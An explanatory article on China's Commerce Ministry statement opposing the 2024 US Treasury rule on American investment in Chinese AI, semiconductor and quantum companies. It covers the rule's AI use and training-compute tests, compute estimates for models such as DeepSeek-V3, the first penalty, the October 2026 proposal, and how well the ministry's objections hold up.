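# China's Commerce Ministry and the 2024 US rule on investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology

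## What did the Commerce Ministry say, and what was it answering?

On 28 October 2024 the US Treasury issued a regulation that bans some American investments in Chinese companies working on artificial intelligence, semiconductors or quantum technology, and requires investors to report others. Lawyers and officials call it the final rule because it followed a published draft. On 30 October China's Ministry of Commerce, which oversees trade and foreign investment, responded with a six-sentence statement opposing it. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

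The US government had long screened incoming foreign investment and licensed exports of sensitive goods. The final rule added a comparable programme for outbound investment, meaning investment by Americans or American firms in companies abroad.

### How the rule came about

The rule's legal basis is Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2023. Biden used the order to declare a national emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies with military uses, and told the Treasury to write rules for American investors. *Treasury Issues Final Rule on Outbound Investments to China*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, mentions two rounds of public comment. The first, in August 2023, was on an outline of the programme, and the second was on a full draft, which the Treasury released in June 2024 and formally published in July. China Daily reported that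 the Commerce Ministry objected to that draft within days.

Robinson Cole's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* (2025) points out that the annex to the executive order names only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a "country of concern."

Because China has plenty of capital, the US had to justify the rule by more than money. On a background call with reporters, archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House emphasized the "intangible benefits" of American investment. A well-known American investor raises a young company's standing, gives it practical help, introduces it to other investors and potential recruits, opens markets and makes later fundraising easier. The Edge Malaysia (2024) quoted the administration making the same point about managerial assistance and talent networks. The White House said that China had exploited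 American investments to build up its military and intelligence capabilities, and that the rule was meant to stop this.

This reasoning helps to explain why the Treasury's rule covers joint ventures but not the purchase of a few listed shares through a broker. A joint venture partner brings contacts and advice, while someone who buys shares this way does not.

### Who must comply, and with what

The duties fall on "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must also take reasonable steps to keep the foreign companies it controls out of deals that the rule would forbid the parent from making.

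On 4 November 2024, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2024), the weekly trade bulletin of a Shenzhen city office, published one of the clearer outlines of the rule, a summary of the Treasury's explanation. A deal falls under the rule when it meets three conditions.

The deal must be a covered transaction. Covered transactions include buying equity, buying or converting an instrument that can turn into equity, and making a loan that gives the lender certain rights over the borrower. They also include forming a joint venture, building a new operation, and investing in some foreign funds as a limited partner (an investor who has no say in running the fund).

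The other party must also be a covered foreign person, which in the simplest case is a Chinese person or company engaged in a technology activity that the rule lists. A company registered elsewhere, such as in Singapore, counts as Chinese if Chinese persons own at least half of it. The definition also covers a company that holds shares, a board seat or certain powers in a Chinese business engaged in a listed activity, if such businesses account for more than half of the company's revenue or of certain other financial measures. Without that provision, an American could invest in a Chinese chip designer through its offshore parent.

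The investor must also know the relevant facts, or have reason to. According to the 深圳市商务发展促进中心 bulletin, knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and anything a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have turned up, even if the investor never asked.

Deals that meet these tests fall into two groups. US persons may not make a prohibited transaction at all. They may make a notifiable transaction, but must report it to the Treasury within 30 days of completing it. The technology decides the group:

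- In semiconductors, the ban covers certain chip-design software, certain manufacturing and advanced-packaging tools, the design or production of certain advanced chips, advanced packaging itself, and supercomputers. Investments in the design, production or packaging of other chips are notifiable.
- In quantum technology there is no notifiable group. The rule bans investment in quantum computers and their critical components, and in certain sensing and communication systems.
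- In AI, the line depends on what a system is for and how much computation went into training it.

Under the US rule, investors classify their own deals and bear the risk of getting it wrong, because officials don't review each one. Foreigners buying into American companies can ask the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to clear a deal, but Americans investing in China have no similar option, apart from a narrow exemption that the Treasury can grant in the national interest.

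The rule exempts several kinds of investment, most importantly publicly traded securities. An American may therefore buy the listed shares of a Chinese chipmaker, provided the purchase brings no more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder. A limited partner may commit up to $2 million to a fund, or more if the fund agrees by contract not to use the money for deals the rule covers. The rule also exempts certain derivatives.

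The penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. When the rule came out, the maximum civil fine was $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The Treasury can order an investor to sell and can refer suspected crimes to the Attorney General. A wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

### The ministry's answer

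The ministry put its October 2024 statement on its website, according to Han and Zhang's English report for Xinhua, *China strongly opposes U.S. rule on investment restrictions against China*. The fullest English version is *Spokesperson of the Chinese Ministry of Commerce answers questions* (2024), from the financial news service Zhitong, which prints both the reporter's question and the reply. The question dates the rule to 29 October because an afternoon announcement in Washington comes out the next morning in Beijing.

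The spokesperson began with diplomatic formalities, saying that China firmly opposed the rule, had "lodged solemn representations" (a formal protest) with the United States, and reserved the right to take measures. The spokesperson then made five claims.

1. **The United States has stretched the idea of national security too far.** Zhitong has "generalized" where Han and Zhang have "overstretched". The verb behind both is very probably 泛化, to make something general. The ministry used it for the same complaint in October 2026, when it opposed a proposal to replace the rule, as reported by 谢 (2026), in *商务部回应美发布新版对外投资限制拟议规则*.
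2. **The restrictions are discriminatory, and "a typical non-market practice".** The spokesperson did not explain either term. The first presumably refers to the fact that the rule applies to one country. The second turns an American phrase around: US trade officials routinely accuse China of non-market practices, by which they mean subsidies and state direction of industry.
3. **Most of the affected industries have nothing to do with national security, yet the ban reaches them all.** The spokesperson named chips, AI and quantum computing as the fields concerned.
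4. **The rule harms companies in both countries**, because it disrupts their normal business with each other.
5. **American business groups and companies have themselves warned against it.** On this account the restrictions will lead American firms to give up the Chinese market to competitors from other countries, at serious cost to the United States.

The ministry did not name the groups it had in mind. One American group, the US-China Business Council, did complain that week. The council, which represents more than 270 companies, asked the Treasury for further guidance on 31 October. The council's *USCBC Urges Treasury Department to Provide Further Guidance* (2024) argued that unanswered questions about the rule's provisions could hurt multinationals' ability to do business globally. The request came a day too late to be the ministry's source, and asking for clearer drafting is milder than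 warning about losing China.

The ministry closed its statement by asking the United States to respect the laws of the market economy, clarify the limits of national security in economic and trade matters, stop "politicizing and weaponizing" trade, and create a good environment for cooperation. Of these requests, the United States could meet only the one about the limits of security by redrafting a regulation. In October the ministry did not ask for the rule's withdrawal, though in June it had asked Washington to lift its restrictions on investment in China.

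The spokesperson also did not say what measures China might take or what would trigger them. Wang (2024) reported in the China Daily article *China against latest US' restrictive investment measures* that China promised countermeasures "if necessary", which is firmer than reserving the right to take them.

The ministry did not address the main American argument. It said nothing about the contacts and management help that come with American investment, or about the Chinese military. It mentioned AI only once, in a list of sectors. The spokesperson did not discuss the amount of training computation or the uses of AI that bring a developer under the rule.

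### "Restricted" or "prohibited"?

The third claim is the easiest to check against the text of the rule, and the English versions differ most on it. Besides the three versions already mentioned, Export Compliance Daily's *China Objects to New US Outbound Investment Rules* (2024) gives an unofficial translation, and Global Times' *China lodges representations to US over investment restrictions* (2024) gives a paraphrase.

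| Version | What is unrelated to security | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhitong | most of the "areas" named | "all be subject to U.S. prohibitions" |
| Han and Zhang | "most industries related to these fields" | "all be affected by the U.S. ban" |
| Export Compliance Daily | "vast majority of industries related to these areas" | "all be restricted by the U.S. ban" |
| Global Times | "most areas within these sectors" | "still fall under US bans" |
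| Wang | "vast majority of related industries" | "still be subjected to the US bans" |

The difference matters because the rule bans some deals and only requires investors to report others. The ministry misdescribed the rule if it said that investment in all these industries would be prohibited, but was more accurate if it said that all of it would be restricted.

The five translations narrow down the Chinese wording but cannot settle it. All five use a noun meaning ban or prohibition and differ only in the verb. "Restricted by the U.S. ban" contains both of the supposedly rival words, and a Chinese phrase built that way could easily have produced the other four translations. The ministry most likely said that a US ban would reach all these industries, which is a weaker claim than saying that every investment in them would become illegal. It still describes the rule loosely, because the spokesperson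 mentioned a ban but not the deals that investors only have to report. The Shenzhen bulletin, published five days later, told local companies about both categories.

In the middle column, Zhitong's English has the ministry saying that most of the named fields are themselves unrelated to security, which would be a surprising claim about chips, AI and quantum computing. In the other four versions, the ministry is talking about industries connected with those fields, or areas within them, such as making chips for washing machines. This narrower claim is more likely to be what the ministry meant, because it makes more sense and four of the five versions support it.

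### The Foreign Ministry and Hong Kong

The Foreign Ministry responded before the Commerce Ministry did. On 29 October its spokesperson Lin Jian said that China firmly opposed the restrictions, had protested to the United States and would take "all necessary measures" to defend its rights and interests, according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. restrictions on investment in Chinese tech* (2024). The Commerce Ministry's statement, which reserved the right to act, was more careful. It is the better guide to what Beijing had decided, because "all necessary measures" is a stock Foreign Ministry phrase and the Commerce Ministry runs China's export controls and its blacklist of foreign companies. Neither ministry announced a countermeasure.

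Hong Kong's government objected on the same day as Lin, since the rule treats the city as part of China. Its spokesman accused American politicians of acting out of their own political interests and said that the United States would "ultimately reap the consequences", above all for its trade surplus with the city. Unlike the ministries in Beijing, HKSAR Government (2024) backed its protest with figures:

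- Goods trade between Hong Kong and the United States came to HK$472.2 billion (US$60.3 billion) in 2023.
- The stock of American direct investment in the city stood at HK$351.4 billion (US$45 billion) at the end of 2022, the sixth largest from any source.
- Over ten years the United States had run a surplus of US$271.5 billion with Hong Kong, its largest with any trading partner.

These numbers show how much business the two places do with each other, but they are a poor measure of what the rule puts at risk. The rule does not apply to trade in goods, and the investment total covers every industry in the city, including banking and property.

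## Which Chinese AI developers does the rule cover?

The final rule covers only AI developers that meet either its test of use or its test of training computation, although the Commerce Ministry's October 2024 statement treated AI as a single field. In the explanation it published with the rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the US Treasury confirmed that American investment in other AI applications is unrestricted.

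| Test | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the developer for such use | Designed for such use, but not exclusively; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations |

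### What the system is for

The use test distinguishes what a system is "designed" for from what it is "intended" for. The Treasury gives "design" its plain English meaning, which includes planning a system for a specific function. A developer designs a system for military use if it has a potential military use in mind while developing the system. Intention concerns what the developer wants people to do with the system, whatever its original purpose. For example, a company that builds an image-recognition model for shops and later decides to sell it to the army did not design the model for military use, but it now intends that use, so Americans may not invest.

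If a developer designs an AI system partly for military use, the deal is only notifiable, but it is prohibited if the developer also intends the military to use the system. Few companies design a system partly for military use without intending the military to use it, so the notifiable category probably covers developers that kept a military use open without pursuing it, and perhaps some that dropped the idea.

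Commenters on the 2024 draft warned that investors would struggle to tell "designed" from "exclusively designed". One proposed replacing "designed to be used" with "may be used". Investors would then not have had to guess what a system was designed for, but they would have had to report deals involving many ordinary AI systems, since a model that sorts holiday photographs may also be able to sort satellite images. The US Treasury kept its wording and suggested evidence to consider, such as who funds the developer, who its customers are and what data it trains on. It conceded that design intent can be hard to establish at an early-stage startup, and said the assessment depends on the information available at the time of the deal.

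The Treasury also argued that the compute test would sometimes make it unnecessary to ask what a system is designed for. That is true for reporting, since an investor has to report a deal with a developer whose system was trained with more than 10²³ operations, whatever its purpose. But if the figure is between 10²³ and 10²⁵, the investor still has to find out whether the developer intends a military use, because the deal is banned if it does.

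Commenters had a similar worry about mass surveillance. The draft listed features such as image recognition, location tracking and the mining of text, audio or video, and they feared that any commercial product with one of these would automatically count as a surveillance system. The final text clarifies that these are only examples of features that could contribute to mass surveillance.

The remaining notifiable uses have large civilian markets. They include digital forensics, which is recovering evidence from computers and phones, and penetration testing, which is attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, usually at the owner's request. Robot control is probably the broadest of these uses, and the Treasury gave it no exemptions for civilian sectors.

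The first penalty under the rule concerned an investment in a robotics company. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the startup investor Plug and Play, put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. An American parent must report its foreign subsidiaries' notifiable deals as well as its own, and Amidi did not report this one. The Treasury fined it $200,000, more than twice the value of the stake, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*, a note by the law firm Simpson Thacher. Robot control is the most likely reason the deal was notifiable, given what Noematrix makes.

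### How much computation went into training

The compute test counts all the calculations that went into training a model, so it measures a total and not the speed of a computer. Integer and floating-point operations (arithmetic on whole numbers and on decimals) both count. Where a developer does not publish the total, outsiders can estimate it with a standard approximation:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

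Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that it trains on. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024, depends on counting the right parameters. The model has 671 billion parameters, according to DeepSeek's technical report, but it is a "mixture of experts", so only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That makes an investment in the company notifiable. An investor who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly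 conclude that the deal was illegal.

Two other well-known Chinese models from 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, are close to V3 by their developers' published figures. The table compares them with two hypothetical models, one of which is "dense", meaning it uses all its parameters for every token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Result on compute alone |
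|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable |
| Invented dense model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited |
| Invented biological model | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The reporting threshold is low by the standards of these models. A dense model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, crosses it after training on 2.4 trillion tokens. The threshold for the ban is much higher. DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used, to reach 10²⁵ operations. On these figures, a serious Chinese developer of language models in 2025 was almost certain to be notifiable, but some of the best-known models were below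 the threshold for the ban.

### Why the Treasury chose these numbers

The 2024 draft listed three possible thresholds for the ban (10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations) and three for reporting (10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵). Several commenters wanted the ban to begin at 10²⁶, arguing that this was more likely to single out the systems that pose acute threats and would match President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵ operations. No commenter expressed a preference among the reporting options.

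The US Treasury chose the middle option for the ban and the lowest for reporting. Officials had looked at the number and origin of known models at each level of training compute from 10²³ to 10²⁶, and at forecasts of how that compute would grow. They based the reporting threshold on how many publicly known Chinese models it would cover. They said the thresholds for the ban would cover "a number of models" from China with national security implications, but did not say how many.

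This approach probably explains why the Treasury rejected a threshold of 10²⁶. Very likely no Chinese developer had reached that level in 2024, in which case the threshold would have banned nothing. But a threshold based on one year's models goes out of date as developers train larger ones. The Treasury expected this, and the rule requires the Treasury Secretary to reassess the thresholds periodically. The department said it would not expect to apply a new threshold to past investments.

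Biological models drew more disagreement. One commenter proposed the 10²⁴ threshold that the Treasury adopted for models trained mainly on sequences such as DNA or proteins. Another wanted only a reporting duty, arguing that the evidence linking training compute to biological risk is inconclusive and that the government would learn more about such models from the reports. Under the adopted threshold, the hypothetical biological model in the table is off limits to American investors, although training it took little more than a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3.

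### What the compute test misses

The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's technical report shows V3 beating it on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the computation. If Meta had been Chinese, the rule would have banned US investment in it, while only requiring investors to report investments in DeepSeek, which had the stronger model.

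Developers can also improve a model after the main training run with little additional compute. DeepSeek made R1, its first widely known reasoning model, by training V3 further. R1 was far better at mathematics than V3 but took only slightly more compute to train in total.

The test also doesn't cover the large computing clusters that developers need to train frontier systems. One commenter asked the Treasury to ban investment in these clusters and suggested technical criteria, including networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The Treasury replied that it would consider something similar in future, but needed more time to work out how to exclude clusters that serve ordinary commercial customers.

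One advantage of the compute test over the use test is that an investor with two published figures can apply it without guessing anyone's intentions. One commenter accepted the compute test's limitations but called it easier to administer than the alternatives.

### Who counts as a developer

Many companies build on someone else's model instead of training their own. Under the rule, such a company is a developer if it makes a "substantive" modification to the model. The US Treasury added that word after a commenter asked it to leave out companies that adapt technology they have bought for their own use. Substantive modifications include improving a model's performance, adapting it for a new purpose and removing its safeguards, but not routine maintenance.

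A separate exception applies to companies that customise, configure or fine-tune (train a little further, usually on specialised data) another company's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use. A Chinese manufacturer can therefore fine-tune a model to screen its own email for attacks without making US investment in it notifiable, even though cybersecurity is one of the listed uses. The exception does not extend to military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or to digital forensics, penetration testing and robot control. The same manufacturer would probably be covered if it fine-tuned a model to run the robots on its assembly line.

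Commercial products get no such protection. A Chinese startup that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 into a legal assistant and sells it has probably developed an AI system, and training that system took far more than 10²³ operations, even though DeepSeek carried out nearly all of them. Read literally, the rule makes investment in the startup notifiable. An investor could argue that only the startup's own training should count. The Treasury did not address this case when it explained the exception.

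A company does not come under the rule just because it sells a product or service to a Chinese AI developer, but it can if it carries out a listed activity itself.

### Companies on American blacklists

The rule is stricter with companies that the US government has already blacklisted. Any activity that would normally make an investment notifiable makes it prohibited if the Chinese company is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions, or on one of several similar lists. The Treasury reasoned that the government had already found these companies to be a threat to American interests.

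The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, to the Entity List in January 2025. If Zhipu and a competitor that was not on the list had each trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, an American could have bought a private stake in the competitor and reported it, but could not have bought one in Zhipu.

The rule covers a listed company only if the company also carries out a covered activity. Investors also cannot treat the lists as complete. One commenter asked the US Treasury to publish the names of all covered companies so that investors could check them automatically. The Treasury refused, saying that such a list would change constantly and would probably leave companies out.

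### The October 2026 proposal

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop both AI tests. Its draft, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), implements the COINS Act, a 2025 law that puts the investment programme into statute. The draft would prohibit investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Investors would no longer have the option of only reporting AI deals, according to Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026), which cites the Treasury's fact sheet.

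"Superintelligence" here is only a new official name for AI, introduced by President Trump in an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the Treasury cites. The term is misleading because it usually means AI far more capable than any human, so a ban on investing in its developers would sound narrow. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), an analysis by a research firm, says the proposed definition includes anything that runs on a model, from software agents to industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

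DeepSeek and other developers in the notifiable range would move into the prohibited one. The change would be greater for developers that the present rule doesn't cover. Americans may now invest freely in a Chinese startup that trains a small model to translate menus, provided the training takes fewer than 10²³ operations and the model isn't for a listed use. The proposal would prohibit that investment. The Commerce Ministry's complaint in 2024 that a US ban covered whole industries was imprecise at the time, but it would be close to accurate for AI if the Treasury adopted the proposal.

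Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the regulation would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Amidi's stake in Noematrix exceeded $50,000, so a similar deal would become illegal even if the investor reported it.

The definition of "develop" would also matter more, because without the use and compute tests it would be the main thing separating companies that develop AI from those that only use it. The US Treasury says the draft carries over certain definitions and concepts from the current rule. Without an exception like the current one for internal fine-tuning, a flat ban could cover manufacturers, banks and hospitals that adapt a model for their own staff.

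Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which means no single benchmark can now identify the advanced models. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama supports that explanation, but the Treasury did not have to cover every system. It could have lowered the threshold for the ban or added a measure of what models can do. The proposed flat ban would also largely end reporting on AI investments. The Treasury defended reporting in 2024 as a way to see where American money was going and to inform later policy, and it received about 100 notifications, for chips and AI together, in the rule's first 21 months.

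Lawyers differ on how large a change this is. Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) calls the changes to the technologies and countries covered "modest", though it counts the AI restrictions among the most significant. WilmerHale calls the AI provision "significantly more restrictive" than the current one. WilmerHale's description is better, because the change would prohibit deals that are now notifiable as well as deals that are now unregulated.

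The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and must issue a final regulation by 13 March 2027. The proposal is not retroactive, and the use and compute tests remain in force in the meantime.

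## Do the ministry's objections hold up?

The ministry's complaint about breadth fits the final rule's chip provisions better than its AI ones. A Chinese AI developer can stay outside the rule by training small models for uses the rule does not list, but a Chinese chip company is covered whatever integrated circuits it makes. US investments in chips that are not banned must still be reported, even if the chips are cheap ones for washing machines.

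### Old chips, surgical robots and farms

Commenters on the 2024 draft told the US Treasury that chips made with "legacy" or "mature" processes are generally available and pose little risk. They asked the Treasury to limit the rule to chips subject to US export controls. The Treasury refused, answering that even old chips could help advance China's military and surveillance capabilities, and that American know-how is especially valuable in an industry with such complex research and manufacturing. It added that an investment rule may need to cover technologies upstream of those under US export controls.

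The Treasury also rejected requests for exemptions by sector. One commenter wanted to protect investment cooperation with China in healthcare, education and agriculture. The Treasury replied that a system built for a listed use, or trained with more than 10²³ operations, could add to military or intelligence capabilities. The rule covers a large model adapted for schools, though not a small one that spots crop disease.

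Others asked the Treasury to leave medical and automotive uses out of the provision on AI that controls robots. Officials admitted that this provision may cover consumer and civilian products. They considered exempting robots used in direct patient care and robots with little autonomy, but decided that the government would then miss too many deals. An American who buys a private stake in a Chinese company developing AI for surgical robots therefore has to report it.

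But the investor only has to report the deal, unless the company is on a blacklist or the deal meets one of the tests for the ban. The same goes for someone investing in the maker of washing-machine chips. Venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs have all reported deals to the US Treasury. Investments in listed shares, or in AI that meets neither test, don't have to be reported at all. The ministry's claim that a US ban covers all these industries was therefore wrong about most of the ordinary businesses the ministry seems to have had in mind.

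### The dual-use argument

Whether those businesses are "unrelated to national security" is harder to judge, because technology can be dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The US Treasury reasons that the chips and models a civilian company develops can also improve weapons, codebreaking and surveillance. On this view, even a Chinese robot maker with no military plans could become a military supplier, because Beijing directs companies to obtain technology for security purposes and can compel them to share it with the army and the intelligence services. American investors speed up such a company's work with their contacts and expertise.

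The US case depends mostly on the claim about Beijing's power over companies, and the Treasury offered little evidence for it. One commenter objected that the restrictions were based on misconceptions about China's government and businesses. The Treasury answered by quoting the president's finding that countries of concern pursue "comprehensive, long-term strategies" to advance sensitive technologies, which only restates the claim. It could have cited China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, or the official policy of "military-civil fusion". It is much less clear how often the government makes startups hand over their technology.

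The argument also has no obvious limit, since lorries and accounting software could contribute to military capabilities too. The Treasury bans investment where it sees a "particularly acute" threat and asks for a report where a technology "may contribute" to one. The reporting requirement is reasonable as long as a false alarm only means filling in an unnecessary form. The same reasoning is a much weaker basis for a ban, which is the problem with the flat prohibition on AI investment that the Treasury proposed in October 2026.

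The ministry itself takes a broad view of national security. China began reviewing incoming foreign investment under new rules in January 2021, and China Daily's *Ministry* (2021) quoted the ministry's spokesman Gao Feng defending such reviews as "a regular international practice". The reviews cover defence and important agricultural, energy and resources projects. Since the ministry defends reviewing agricultural projects on security grounds, it is badly placed to complain that Washington would not exempt agricultural AI.

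### Discrimination and "non-market practice"

"Discriminatory" is an accurate description of the rule. An American can buy a tenth of a private French AI developer without telling the Treasury, but may have to report buying the same stake in an identical Chinese company, or may be barred from buying it.

The COINS Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The ministry still called the October 2026 proposal discriminatory, Xinhua reported in *China voices firm opposition to US proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026). The ministry has a point, because none of the five added countries has an AI industry comparable to China's.

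Unequal treatment can still be lawful. The US Treasury told commenters that targeted measures against "acute national security risks" are consistent with American trade and investment agreements, but it did not name any. It also uses "acute" only for technologies covered by the investment ban, so on a strict reading this defense does not cover the rule's reporting requirement.

The United States and China have no bilateral investment treaty; they began negotiating one in 2008 and never finished. China could file a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid members to discriminate among one another in trade in goods and services. But those rules barely cover restrictions that a government places on its own investors abroad, so China would first have to show that they apply.

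The United States would then invoke the WTO's security exception. This lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Washington has long argued that each government decides for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In December 2022 another panel found no such emergency when the United States used the exception to defend its order that Hong Kong goods be labelled as made in China, and it rejected that defence.

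The Hong Kong ruling is probably the ministry's best precedent, but it has no legal force because the United States appealed and the WTO's appeals body has no members to hear the case. China might therefore win the argument over the exception and still get no remedy.

China's inbound reviews differ from the American rule in two ways that support the ministry's case. They apply to investors from any foreign country, and officials examine individual deals, so an investor gets an answer. But Beijing has since singled out Americans too, telling three AI developers in April 2026 not to take US capital without clearance, according to Lazarus (2026), *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*.

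The ministry's phrase "non-market practice" is fair in the plain sense of the words, because the rule bars private investors from making certain investments. Directing state money is also a non-market practice. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), written for the data company PitchBook, found that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018.

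### What American business groups said

The ministry said American business groups had warned that US firms would lose the Chinese market to foreign competitors. This claim has some basis, as the Congressional Research Service records that some groups feared foreign firms would take any market share American firms lost in China. The ministry did not mention that the same groups supported the programme's tailored approach.

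The US-China Business Council also had mixed views. In its request for guidance, it backed the government's efforts to protect national security but said the rule "imposes undue impediments on American companies". It asked, among other things, what investors must know, what counts as a joint venture and how to notify the Treasury.

The Semiconductor Industry Association had come closer to the ministry's version in August 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order. The association accepted the need to protect national security and hoped the rules would let American chip companies compete on equal terms in markets including China.

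Many of the comments that the US Treasury summarised, without naming who made them, are about the work of complying with the rule. A few commenters said they could not review everything published about a Chinese company, much of it not in English, in the time that many venture capital deals allow. Another feared "a dramatic chilling effect" if changes in a company's finances complicated later funding rounds. One argued that the rule could backfire by discouraging investments that draw chip suppliers out of China, because it covers some foreign companies with Chinese subsidiaries.

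The Treasury refused to guarantee that investors who completed a fixed set of checks would avoid penalties. But it promised to consider all the circumstances when judging an investor's inquiries, and it exempted shares that Chinese employers give Americans as pay.

The rule does not stop American companies from selling to China, but it can still cause them to lose sales. China requires some foreign firms to produce locally or transfer technology in order to sell there, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the rule bars a company from building a plant or forming a joint venture, the company cannot meet such a demand, and Washington and Beijing are both responsible for the lost sales.

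There is little sign that US investors are leaving China in general. China Daily's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026) cites ministry figures showing that US investment in China rose 7.7% in the first nine months of 2026. That total covers all industries, so investment in chips and AI could still have fallen.

The worry about foreign competitors has more support in biotechnology, which the October 2026 proposal would add to the rule. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury itself is concerned that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese innovation while European ones kept it.

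### American money in Chinese AI

The available figures come from databases that count different things, so they are better evidence of whether investment rose or fell than of how much there was. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 401 deals between 2015 and 2021 in which Americans invested in Chinese AI companies, or 17% of all investment deals in those companies. The 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, including money from other investors in the same rounds. About 91% of them were at venture capital stages, when a company is young and an investor's advice and contacts probably matter most.

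American investors began to pull back from China long before January 2025. US venture investment in Chinese startups of all kinds fell from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, according to Rhodium figures in Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*. Rhodium attributed the fall to a cooler technology market and the trade war. Deals involving foreign investors made up 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

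The totals that Tng and George give for AI venture deals in China, from all investors, also fell early:

| Year | Value | Deals | American policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 1,408 | |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | 1,170 | |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 1,019 | Executive order in August |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 917 | Final rule in October |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 1,013 | Rule in force from January |

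Most of the decline came in 2022, before the executive order. In the rule's first year, the value of deals fell by about 5%, but their number rose by about 10%.

Non-Chinese investors took part in deals worth 9% to 10% of the total at their peak between 2018 and 2021. By 2025 the share was 7.1%, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China’s AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors*, which summarises the PitchBook analysis. If the 2021 share was near the peak, deals with foreign participation fell from about $2.2 billion that year to $750 million in 2025. If the share had held steady, the 2025 figure would still have been only about $1 billion, so most of the fall reflects a smaller market.

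These shares are hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that Chinese AI companies raised 37% of their money in deals involving Americans. One possible reason is that databases differ on whether to count the Chinese arm of an American firm as foreign.

Sequoia Capital and Matrix Partners spun off or renamed their Chinese businesses before the rule was final, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Finalizes Rules Restricting Investment in China* (2024). Sequoia's became HongShan, which still invests in China. Reclassifying such a firm as Chinese reduces recorded American investment even if the same partners keep making the deals. The separation may still have served Washington's purpose, since a startup no longer gets Sequoia's name and American network along with the money.

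Much of the rule's effect probably came this way, from investors who acted before it took effect. China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025) reports that Americans supplied less than 2% of Chinese technology venture capital in the first quarter of 2025, after the rule took effect. One quarter of data is too little to distinguish the rule's effect from the longer decline, and Beijing's own clearance demand complicates any comparison from April 2026 onward.

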